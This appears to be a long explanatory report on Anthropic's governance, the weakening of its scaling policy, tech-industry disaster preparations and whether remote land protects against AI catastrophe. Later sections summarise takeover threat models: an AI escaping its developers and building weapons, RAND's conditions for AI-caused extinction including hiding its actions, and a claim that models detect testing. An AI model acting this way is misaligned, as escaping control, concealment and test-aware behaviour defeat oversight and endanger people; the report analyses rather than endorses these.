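Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global development group, and Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The trust has since recruited more widely, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

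Some effective altruists doubt that the trust does much. They complain that it was slow to make its first appointments and that Anthropic's leaders heavily influence whom it picks. They also point out that one of its board choices, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had shown no notable interest in existential risk. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the trust approves of how the company behaves or defers to it, because it would leave the managers alone either way. The founders also kept majority control of the voting shares when Anthropic went public, according to CNN.

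### The promise to pause

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose in 2023 that if developers believe language models carry existential risk, the only responsible thing to do is to stop building more advanced ones. Dario Amodei countered that researchers need powerful models to study their dangers. He also argued that some advances that make models more dangerous help make them safer too, since a model has to understand language well to notice that it is breaking a rule. His third argument was that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it.

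Roose found this last argument the least convincing because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition increases. Two months later, in September 2023, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which seemed to respond to that worry. In it, Anthropic committed to keep building AI but to stop at points it had set in advance.

The policy sorts models into safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Staff test a model for specific abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. A model with such an ability belongs to a higher level, which requires stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold the model back until that protection was ready. The promise did not normally depend on what competitors were doing.

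A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, since a company doesn't need a policy to make it pause when it has little to lose. Anthropic wrote its conditions down early to try to bind its future managers, who might have billions of dollars at stake and would be good at finding reasons to continue.

Anthropic loosened the policy several times. Critics say it dropped a commitment to plan for pauses, and another to define each safety level before training models at the level below. On 24 February 2026 it announced a third version, whose development Karnofsky had led. Anthropic no longer promised to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show the risks were acceptable. Whether it would delay a dangerous model now depended partly on its competitors. Kaplan told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others raced ahead.

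Kaplan's reason is that whether Anthropic should stop depends on how other companies would react, even if its model is very dangerous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if every company carries on. If Anthropic's withdrawal slowed the race, the chance might fall to 18 per cent, and Anthropic should stop. If less careful companies took its place, the chance might rise to 21 per cent, and stopping would make everyone less safe.

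Karnofsky had reasoned similarly in an interview, speaking only for himself. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If nobody could tell what it wanted, he would ask whether a pause would lead the world to take the warning seriously and pass strict laws, or to laugh at the "safety doomers" and keep racing.

The argument's logic is sound, but it depends on a guess about how others will behave. Anthropic is badly placed to make that guess fairly because its managers and most of its staff own shares that would lose much of their value in a long pause. Transformer reports that some critics accused Karnofsky of motivated reasoning after he argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. If every AI company adopts the same condition, they can also all continue indefinitely, each citing the others as the reason. Other critics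 ask what purpose the policy still serves if Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it becomes too hard to keep.

Amodei defended the change in October 2026, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply in the newsletter thezvi, summarises his case for the new policy as a need for flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic starts a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better when the company is at the front of the field. He listed sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety in the past year. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, but until June it offered them only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks, which he thinks used up much of a lead of several months. He also cited its filters against biological weapons, which are so strict that biologists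 joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point for their own products.

These are real sacrifices, and they count against the view that Anthropic's talk of safety is only marketing. But they don't replace its old commitment from 2023. Anthropic chose when to make each sacrifice and how much to give up, and the commitment was meant to take away some of that choice.

Anthropic had faced a similar complaint before. Moskovitz, an early backer who cared about AI risk, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced that frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. Whether Amodei was unclear or Moskovitz heard more than he said, Moskovitz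 had misunderstood something important about the company he was funding.

### How much effective altruism explains

Kaplan gave Roose an explanation of the dread that had little to do with the movement. He said many recruits arrived thinking that AI was a big deal but doubting the long-term dangers, then started to worry when they saw how fast the company's own models were improving. This must be partly true, because researchers at Anthropic saw evidence that outsiders did not have. But if the models' progress were the whole explanation, other companies with similar models should have been just as fearful, and Roose thought that Anthropic stood out. The colleagues who helped newcomers interpret what they saw probably mattered too, as did self-selection, since some of the people at OpenAI who were most worried about safety had left to start Anthropic.

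The founders' time at OpenAI better explains the company's structure. People who had left a company because they distrusted its leaders would want a board that outsiders could change, whatever their views on charity. Several of the founders had also studied scaling laws, the formulas that predict how capable a model will be from the data and computing power used to train it. This work gave them a reason to expect dangerous models soon. It also helped persuade them that serious safety research required large models of their own, and therefore hundreds of millions of dollars.

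Anthropic had commercial reasons both for and against caution. Its reputation for caution gave its executives more influence with lawmakers and regulators, and some sceptics suspected AI companies of stoking fear to advertise their products. But in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic built a version of Claude and kept it from the public because employees feared misuse, which a company that only wanted attention would not have done. In 2026, Anthropic cited the pressure to keep up with competitors as a reason for weakening the RSP.

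Effective altruism may also have contributed to that revision, although people often assume that more influence from the movement would mean stricter rules. The case for version 3 rests on comparing the expected results of stopping with those of carrying on, as effective altruists usually do when making decisions, and a co-founder of GiveWell led the work. A promise to stop regardless of what others do comes from a different tradition, in which people bind themselves because they don't trust their own later calculations.

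The movement probably influenced the land idea indirectly. It helped fill a small office with people who talked about extinction over lunch. An employee who heard a colleague there give humanity a one-in-five chance of being destroyed within ten years had reason to think about somewhere to go, whether or not that employee had pledged to give to charity.

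## Escape plans in the technology industry, 2015–2026

Rich people in the technology industry were preparing for disasters years before Anthropic was founded. At first, most of them feared epidemics, war or unrest more than AI. Since 2023, AI has played a larger part in the known cases, and some of the people preparing have been salaried researchers.

### Thiel's farm in New Zealand

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days in the country, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Thiel appeals consent decision*. In 2015 he bought a 193-hectare farm near the town of Wānaka. His company, Second Star, later applied to build a lodge there for up to 30 guests. The plans included 11 guest units, an owner's residence and a meditation building (RNZ, 2024).

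A planning panel refused permission in 2022, mainly because the long main building would be too visible from a public walking track and would dominate a protected landscape. Thiel's appeal failed in June 2024, and he took the case no further. *QLDC and Thiel ordered to pay costs after failed lodge proposal* (Harker, 2024) reported that in December 2024 the court ordered Second Star to pay $44,199 towards the costs of a trust that had taken part in the case. Thiel may still be able to build on the farm. A local campaigner against the lodge said in the Otago Daily Times' *Billionaire Thiel’s plans for luxury lodge rejected* that an approved site allows one large house in a "tucked-away location".

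Public records show what Thiel bought in New Zealand and what he wanted to build there, but not why. The proposed lodge, with a meditation building and room for 30 guests, looks more like a luxury retreat than a hideout, though it could have served as both. Sam Altman is the source of better evidence that the property was part of somebody's disaster plans.

### Altman's guns and gold

In 2016 Altman told a group from the start-up Shyp, with a New Yorker reporter present, that he prepared for survival as a hobby. He had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and "a big patch of land" he could fly to in Big Sur, on the Californian coast. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand, according to SFist (2016). Thiel never built the lodge, so Altman must have meant a different house.

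Altman said his friends talked about the end of the world when they got drunk. He thought a lethal synthetic virus had become a real possibility after a Dutch laboratory made bird flu more contagious. The other popular scenarios were an AI "that attacks us" and a nuclear war over scarce resources. Fortune (2023) combined those two, writing that AI uprisings would set off the fighting over resources, which gives AI a bigger role than Altman did. None of his listed supplies is specific to AI, and they suit the other dangers better. Potassium iodide, for instance, protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.

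The only evidence for the hoard is Altman's own description, and he may have been showing off. In October 2023 the Journal's Joanna Stern asked him on stage whether he had a bunker. According to Business Insider, he replied, "I have like structures, but I wouldn't say a bunker," and added that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. The trailer for *Artificial*, a 2026 film about OpenAI, shows him walking through an underground shelter stocked with weapons. NDTV's *Artificial Shows Sam Altman With Guns. What Are Tech Bros Hiding?* points out that there is no credible public evidence that he owns one.

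### Hoffman's estimate

In January 2017, The New Yorker published an article by Evan Osnos about disaster preparations among the very rich. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told him that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires probably had some "apocalypse insurance".

Hoffman's estimate included discreet properties in other countries as well as bunkers, and he compared the decision to buying a holiday home, according to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026). Later writers often treat it as an estimate of how many billionaires own bunkers. domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017), for example, mentions an underground bunker as its example. Plenty of billionaires would own a house somewhere quiet even if they expected no catastrophe. Hoffman was also guessing about his peers without a survey. His figure is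 decent evidence that such talk was common in his circle, but it doesn't reliably show how many people in it expected a catastrophe.

People who described their own preparations are more useful. Quartz lists several from the time:

- Steve Huffman, the chief executive of Reddit, had laser eye surgery because glasses would be hard to find if society fell into chaos.
- Marvin Liao, a partner at a venture capital firm, bought weapons and took archery classes.
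- Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook, bought five remote acres on an island and equipped them with generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

García Martínez's purchase is the closest early match for the Anthropic employees' idea of buying land, because he had been an employee, not the founder of a giant company. AI was not yet the obvious fear. When Osnos appeared on the radio programme Fresh Air, in *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, the presenter Terry Gross opened with a long list of survivalists' fears, from water shortages to nuclear war, that did not include AI.

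Hoffman did mention AI, but he said some of the rich feared a backlash against Silicon Valley as machines took over more jobs. Later events have supported that fear. In April 2026 a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed", according to a Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. Police also charged a Texas man with attempted murder after somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's house. In 2025, 38.1 per cent of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on protection for executives, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021.

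An Anthropic employee in 2026 might therefore want a remote house for reasons unrelated to AI getting out of control. But the retellings of the Journal's report all give an AI-caused catastrophe as the early employees' reason, and in the company's first years few people outside the industry had heard of it, let alone threatened its staff.

### The shelter on Kauai

In December 2023 Wired, which had read the planning documents, reported that Mark Zuckerberg was building an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet on his ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. According to TIME's summary, the shelter would have its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete. Huxiu also describes an escape hatch and a passage to the houses above, and puts the cost of the whole project, including land, at more than $270 million.

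Zuckerberg has never publicly tied the shelter to a particular danger. He insists that it is not a doomsday bunker (Smith, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*) and has called it a "little shelter". It is more than twice the size of an average American family home, but a small part of a compound with at least 30 bedrooms. A rich man on an island with hurricanes might reasonably want a strong room. The separate food and energy supplies suggest that he planned for a longer stay than a storm would require, but they don't show whether he was thinking of AI.

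Surveys of the subject tend to include cases that fit badly. In November 2026 the German magazine Der Spiegel described a handful of technology "cowboys" preparing for the end of civilisation. According to Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, a Swedish summary, its examples included California Forever, a planned city that the investor Marc Andreessen is backing, but a city for 400,000 people in northern California isn't a place to hide. The entrepreneur Martín Varsavsky is a better example. According to HeadTopics' *Luxusbunker für die Apokalypse*, he is interested in the foothills of the Andes in western Argentina because he wants to be far from wherever the end might begin.

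### Shelters for a group

In the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was talking to a group of new researchers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever answered, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He said that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so its core scientists would need protection. He added that nobody would have to go in.

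Karen Hao reported the exchange in *Empire of AI*, and Slashdot reproduced the passage. Her source for the conversation was a researcher who was in the room, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever often spoke of a bunker. Her account is better sourced than any of the retellings about Anthropic.

It is less clear how literally Sutskever meant it. Fortune (2025) treated the bunker as part of his plans for when OpenAI succeeded. VICE also thought he was serious, and took his remark that going in would be optional as an attempt to make the idea sound less mad. The researcher who told Hao about the meeting thought it was closer to religion, and said Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that AGI would bring about "a rapture". But a remark about an optional bunker could easily be a running joke, and nobody has reported a site, a budget or any building work.

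Sutskever probably expected a dangerous period and used the bunker as a half-serious way of talking about it. He repeated the idea to different people and gave a sensible reason for it when challenged, which suggests it was more than a joke. His reason differed from the reported concern of early Anthropic employees that AI might get out of control. He wanted to protect the scientists from hostile governments, and did not suggest that the bunker's walls would stop a superintelligent machine.

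Foundations linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX discussed buying the Pacific island state of Nauru and building shelters on it, according to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), which cites bankruptcy court filings from 2023. They were planning for an event that would kill between 50 and 99.99 per cent of the world's people. The aim, according to a memo quoted in the filings, was to ensure that most effective altruists survived. Nobody carried out the idea.

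In the discussion about Nauru, people close to effective altruism talked about saving the movement's own members first. This complicates the view that effective altruism is a poor explanation for wanting a refuge because it calls for impartial concern for everyone. They could have argued that survivors with the right values would rebuild a better world, but people in almost any group could say the same of themselves. There is no sign that Anthropic's employees knew of the discussion, and the filings concern a few people around FTX rather than the whole movement.

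### Researchers who build their own

Some people who work on AI have since made cheaper preparations. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed a pseudonymous AI researcher, "Henry", who puts the chance that AI will become an existential threat within a few years at about 50 per cent. According to *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, Briefly's summary of Price's article, Henry works at a laboratory focused on safety, gives much of his income to AI safety projects and has given up romantic relationships.

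Henry also builds bioshelters, which are sealed spaces with filtered air that keep germs out. They are relevant to AI because a capable model might help someone engineer a disease. His materials cost less than $10,000. According to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, people who don't want to build their own shelter can buy one for $39,000. It is fair to ask whether anyone who sells shelters is selling fear, but there is less reason to suspect Henry, who spends his own money and gives much of the rest away.

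At these prices, a shelter can be worth building even if the buyer thinks it will probably never help him. Suppose Henry values his life at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use to weigh the costs of safety rules. A $10,000 shelter is worth building if it lowers his chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point. The same holds for remote land, especially for employees whose shares have made them millionaires, so their interest in buying some is only weak evidence of how likely they think a disaster is.

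Other people who fear AI have changed how they save. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told The Atlantic that he no longer saves for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to last that long. This is close to the opposite of Henry's bet, since a shelter is useful only in a disaster that some people survive, and Soares expects one in which neither money nor shelter would save anyone. If he is wrong, he will also be worse off in old age, whereas someone who bought land would still own it.

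### How the land idea compares

Even among people who worked on AI, the known preparations were mostly for threats from other people or from disease. Sutskever was worried about governments, while Henry was worried about germs. The Anthropic employees are unusual if, as ynet reported, they wanted a refuge in case AI itself escaped control. If they feared the collapse of civilisation, as Vesti.az reported, they were more like the survivalists of 2017 than the headlines suggest.

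In all the well-documented cases, individuals bought land or built shelters for themselves or their families. Thiel and García Martínez bought land, Zuckerberg commissioned a shelter and Henry made his own. The two group proposals, at OpenAI and around FTX, were discussed but not carried out. One reason may be that people sharing a refuge must agree on who pays, who gets in and when to leave, while a wealthy individual can buy land without anyone else's agreement. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a group that bought land quietly would not appear in the record.

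On the available evidence, the land idea also seems to have been discussed but not acted on. The Korea Daily's retelling of the Journal's reporting from 27 September says some Anthropic employees were "scouting remote properties" for private refuges. That goes beyond conversation and suggests separate retreats rather than a shared one. But the article is inconsistent. Its headline says technology workers are buying bunkers, which nothing in the text supports, and its opening links the search for land to engineers who had resigned, not to current staff.

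The same article reports that some employees had laptop stickers reading "There is no going back to normal". This is almost certainly the original of "nothing will ever be calm again", which the Chinese site DoNews presented as the creed of a secret group planning its escape. Because the employees displayed the slogan where colleagues could see it, they seem less like conspirators and more like the other people in this history who talked openly about the end of the world, only some of whom ever bought anything.

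## Whether remote land would protect anyone from AI

Remote land would be close to useless against an AI that set out to kill everyone, but it could help people survive a pandemic or a long blackout caused by AI. The early Anthropic employees' idea therefore looks foolish or fairly sensible depending on which of these dangers they feared.

Well before Anthropic existed, researchers studied refuges, which are places prepared so that some people survive a catastrophe elsewhere. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, called building one a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when other survivors could not. A family that only wants to save itself can ignore the recovery, but the land helps only if its members would have died at home.

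Nick Beckstead, then at the University of Oxford, called disasters that would kill even people in refuges "overkill". He included runaway AI, along with an alien invasion, but he discussed it in only a sentence or two and had in mind an AI that is itself the enemy. Besides that risk, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists other ways AI could do harm: terrorists could use it to cause destruction, governments or companies could use it to seize power, and it could lead to mass unemployment and the side effects of very rapid change.

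### An AI that kills everyone

The strongest case that hiding would fail comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops Yudkowsky's long-standing warning about superintelligent AI. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that such an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect", so the AI wouldn't have to look for anyone in hiding.

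A reviewer for The Spectator retold the book's story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developers and builds a laboratory for robots and biological weapons in a remote barn. Later its tiny machines multiply, solar cells darken the sky, crops fail and the oceans boil. In this story, a family in the mountains of Idaho might live a little longer than one in San Francisco, but both would die of the same causes.

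An AI that consumed fewer resources might leave a few scattered households alone, though Soares doubts it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that killing people would be easier than watching them forever in case they built a competing AI, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" If he is right, hiding with AI researchers would be especially dangerous, since few others would know how to build a competitor. They would also be easy to find. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and a few of them could search land registries, satellite images and old messages about buying remote land.

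Researchers at RAND started from the opposite view. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three methods:

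- **Nuclear weapons** would probably fail. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed would most likely leave survivors.
- **Disease** might work. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of germs could probably come close to 100 per cent. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
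- **Heat** might work too. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, far more powerful than carbon dioxide, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for people to live.

So the team could not fully defend its hypothesis, but it found that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks that each scenario would be immensely challenging to carry out, but that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

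In the disease scenario, 800,000 of eight billion people survive, or one in 10,000. The survival of isolated communities is encouraging for anyone with remote land, but those odds offer little comfort to any one person, even if the species survives. In the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, one participant adds that an AI in control would not need to hurry. This is a good answer to RAND if the AI keeps both its control and its goal of killing everyone, because it would then have time to kill the remaining survivors.

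Critics dispute how likely this is. A Lawfare review of the book treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would manage to overthrow humanity. Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that AI models are much less single-minded than they assume.

Remote land would help only in an AI disaster that did not kill everyone. People might, for example, defeat a hostile AI after it had released a disease or shut down the power grid. The land would be useless if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and unnecessary if AI never does serious harm.

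### An engineered pandemic

Distance is most useful against disease, because a germ that spreads from person to person can reach a remote place only if an infected person goes there. Terrorists might use AI to design such a germ, or an AI might design one without human direction. A family with remote land would have to notice the outbreak, leave before any of them caught the disease, and stay away from other people until a vaccine arrived or the outbreak ended.

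The Covid-19 pandemic provides some evidence that isolation protects people. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which places cope best with global catastrophes. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

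A plot of land in Montana is not an island, though, and longer border closures were associated with fewer Covid deaths on islands but not elsewhere. A household with neighbours, a road and a weekly trip to the shops would also struggle to isolate itself.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who have spent years studying which islands would make the best refuges, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people each in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020). Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind, according to New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark*. The order depends on the measures they chose and how they weighted them, and they left out how quickly each country could close its borders. In an article for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, they and their colleagues judged that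 a closure would probably come too late unless officials had designed the procedures beforehand.

A family would have the same problem. Most outbreaks stay small, so a family that fled at every alarming report would soon tire of it, but if they waited for proof, they might already be infected when they left. They would also need food and medicine for many months. Beckstead adds that an attacker could spread a disease from aircraft or through animals, which would make distance less useful. A sealed bioshelter like Henry's might protect a family better for less money, and it would not have to be remote.

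### War, blackouts and hunger

AI could also contribute to a war, or help attackers shut down power grids. Jehn and colleagues cover nuclear war and large cyberattacks, though not an AI takeover. They screened 3,200 documents, kept 75 and added 77 that specialists suggested. They found no place that copes well with every kind of catastrophe. Australia did best. However, they warn that a small group of researchers has written much of the work on Australia and New Zealand, and that other countries might do as well if anyone studied them.

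In a long blackout, water pumps, refrigerators and petrol stations stop working. Jehn and colleagues write that cities, which depend on constant food deliveries, quickly become "death traps". A household with a well, firewood and a large store of food would be much better off for some months. After that, it would have to grow its own food without bought fertiliser or fuel, and few software engineers know how to do that.

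Nuclear war, by contrast, would make the United States one of the worst places to own a refuge. The country would be a main target, and soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across the northern hemisphere. Jehn and colleagues also cite a study in which deep frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes the whole American mainland.

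In a later study, Boyd and Wilson estimated which islands could still feed themselves after a war. They took the calories each country produces per person and reduced them by the losses other researchers had modelled for wars of three sizes. American food production fell by 10.5 per cent in the mildest case, 59.3 per cent in the middle one and 98.9 per cent in the worst. Only five of the 38 islands in the data still produced 2,200 calories per person per day in the worst case, about enough to avoid losing weight. They were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

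The worst case may be too pessimistic. It assumes 150 million tonnes of soot, while another estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is about 30 million, close to the middle case. Boyd and Wilson also revised some of their figures before publication, though their main conclusions stayed the same. Even in the middle case, America would lose more than half of its food, and people with stored food would live near many who were hungry.

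Peter Thiel's choice of New Zealand suited this danger better than land in the United States would. But Boyd and Wilson warn that New Zealand imports all its diesel and other refined fuel, has closed its only refinery and moves nearly all its food by road. If trade stopped, the country could have plenty of food and still fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming. A private estate there would have the same shortages of fuel, spare parts and medicine as the rest of the country.

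### Unrest and the slow loss of influence

Amodei also worries that AI could put huge numbers of people out of work. If that led to riots, a house far from any city would keep its owners away from them. But riots rarely kill more than a small share of a city's residents, so the owners would escape a fairly small risk. Remoteness could even hurt an AI executive with personal enemies, because the police would take longer to arrive.

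Land would help least if people lost their influence gradually. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI because it could make them faster and at lower cost. Once those institutions no longer needed people as workers or soldiers, they would have less reason to listen to the public. According to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of research on this "gradual disempowerment" thinks it could end in extinction, just as a sudden revolt by AI could.

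If AI gradually reduced people's influence over courts and governments, there would be no particular day on which to flee. Landowners would also keep their property only as long as those institutions recognised their title. Beckstead left slow changes like this, such as the rise of a totalitarian regime, out of his analysis because he thought refuges would do little about them.

### What one family would gain

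A private buyer can put these considerations into a simple formula:

*gain in survival = chance of a catastrophe with survivors × chance of reaching the land in time × cut in the risk of dying once there*

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee sees a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that some people survive. If it happens, she has a 50 per cent chance of reaching her land in time, and being there cuts her risk of dying from 60 per cent in the city to 20 per cent. The land then raises her overall chance of survival by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

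Even a difference that small could justify the price. If she values her life at $10 million, as in the earlier example of Henry's shelter, one percentage point is worth $100,000. For a family of four it is worth $400,000, which would buy a good deal of remote land, and she could sell the land later if nothing happened.

The benefit depends heavily on whether she can reach the land. If roads are blocked, or the crisis develops within hours, she might have only a 10 per cent chance of getting there, and her gain would fall to a fifth of a percentage point. If she lived there all year, she would already be there when disaster struck, and the gain would double from one percentage point to two. But she would probably have to give up her job in San Francisco, and she would face the ordinary dangers of long drives and distant hospitals every year.

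Outcomes that kill everyone add nothing to the land's value, because the buyer would die wherever she was. According to Mint, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. An estimate like that cannot by itself justify buying land. The land could be worth $400,000 to someone who accepts his figure and also expects disasters with survivors, but nothing to a colleague who accepts the same figure and thinks AI will either kill everyone or do no great harm.

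### Whether a refuge could save humanity

A refuge meant to preserve the species has to meet a different standard from one meant to save a family. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to work out when one would make a difference. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, started from a pattern that appears in records of wars, earthquakes and some other disasters. The chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s is roughly

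*P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)*

*k* is a constant, and α describes how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. For deaths in war, α is about 0.41. Wars that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore about 39 per cent as common, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars.

No records exist of disasters that killed nearly everyone, so Hanson had to guess how the pattern continues. If everybody is about equally vulnerable, a strong enough disaster kills everyone, and his figures put the yearly chance of one at roughly one in 1,000. If people differ a lot in how well they can survive, because of distance, wealth or health, some survive much longer, and the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people falls to one in 500,000. He took 100 as the smallest group that could restart humanity, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia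 and the Americas.

Refuges make sense only if people differ in how vulnerable they are, because only then is there a real chance that a few extra survivors will determine whether humanity survives. Everyone would be about equally vulnerable to an AI that could find and kill anyone, and Hanson advises preventing such dangers. He called his own analysis "very crude", and he drew his numbers from natural disasters, wars and plagues, so they don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

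Hanson thought a good refuge might have to be secret or well defended, because starving outsiders could loot it. He also suggested filling it with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since 100 people could not run an industrial society. In 2022, Anthropic's small staff and their partners and children might have numbered close to 100, but they would have had almost none of the skills he wanted.

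Beckstead was more sceptical than Hanson because many people are already in places that would serve as refuges. Switzerland has shelters for nearly everyone who lives there, American nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 who can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and more than 100 peoples live largely out of contact with the rest of the world. In most disasters that people could survive, a new refuge would add very little to the food, skills and population that remained. He thought refuges were most promising in a famine or social collapse, where a hidden group with the right supplies and skills might stay organised when others could not.

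He guessed that preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or preparing to produce food in an emergency, would do more good, but he did not compare the costs in detail. He also considered only one catastrophe at a time, so he may have undervalued refuges if, for example, a pandemic followed a war. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra were more hopeful in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015). But they had in mind shelters underground or in space that, unlike a farmhouse in Wyoming, could run without help from the Earth's surface.

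### Whether an effective altruist would buy land

GiveWell paid for Beckstead's research, so the movement had already looked into refuges six years before Anthropic's founding and concluded that the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

By the movement's own arithmetic, private land does much worse than a purpose-built refuge. In the example above, $400,000 spent on land raises four people's chances of survival by one percentage point each, which saves 0.04 lives in expectation. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the same money saves 80 lives, or 2,000 times as many. An early Anthropic employee who gave away shares could save even more through the company's matching scheme.

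Spending on prevention could also save far more lives than buying the land. Suppose a catastrophe would kill half of the world's eight billion people. If $400,000 of safety research lowered its probability by one in a billion, the research would save four lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as the land. Nobody can measure such a tiny change, and the research might achieve nothing, so this comparison is much less reliable than the one with an ordinary charity.

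The lives a safety researcher might go on to save are a poor reason to buy remote land. An effective altruist could reply that they make the researcher's life worth more than one life, which is a reasonable argument for wearing a seat belt. But land is useful only after prevention has failed, when the researcher may have no computers to work with and no AI left to make safe.

However, effective altruists do not have to justify every purchase this way. Baum (2015) observes in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that many people care only about the near future, or only about themselves and their communities. Most effective altruists care about those things too. An employee who had pledged a tenth of his income to charity could spend some of the rest on a cabin in the woods, as other people do on a holiday home, without believing that it would help anyone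 else.

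## The AI risk alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a little-known researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic because AI companies were putting everyone's lives at risk. Within a week, the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for slower development. President Donald Trump was calling the danger a hoax, and his officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The Journal's report on the land idea came out after these events, around 26 September. The effective altruism movement's fullest replies came in October and November.

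The Wall Street Journal reported that a few early Anthropic employees had considered buying remote land in case AI got out of control. The story might have drawn little attention in a quieter month, but by late September the press was covering even what Anthropic's staff told one another about the end of the world.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked in AI for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprint of a Journal profile, describes how he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and later joined London's rationalists. Many of Anthropic's first employees came to the subject in much the same way, but Coxon joined the company about five years after its founding, so he did not hear firsthand what they said about buying land.

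Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The founders had started Anthropic for that reason, which Coxon no longer accepted.

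In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He did not reveal any accidents or secret documents. He also said that models now routinely notice when researchers are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

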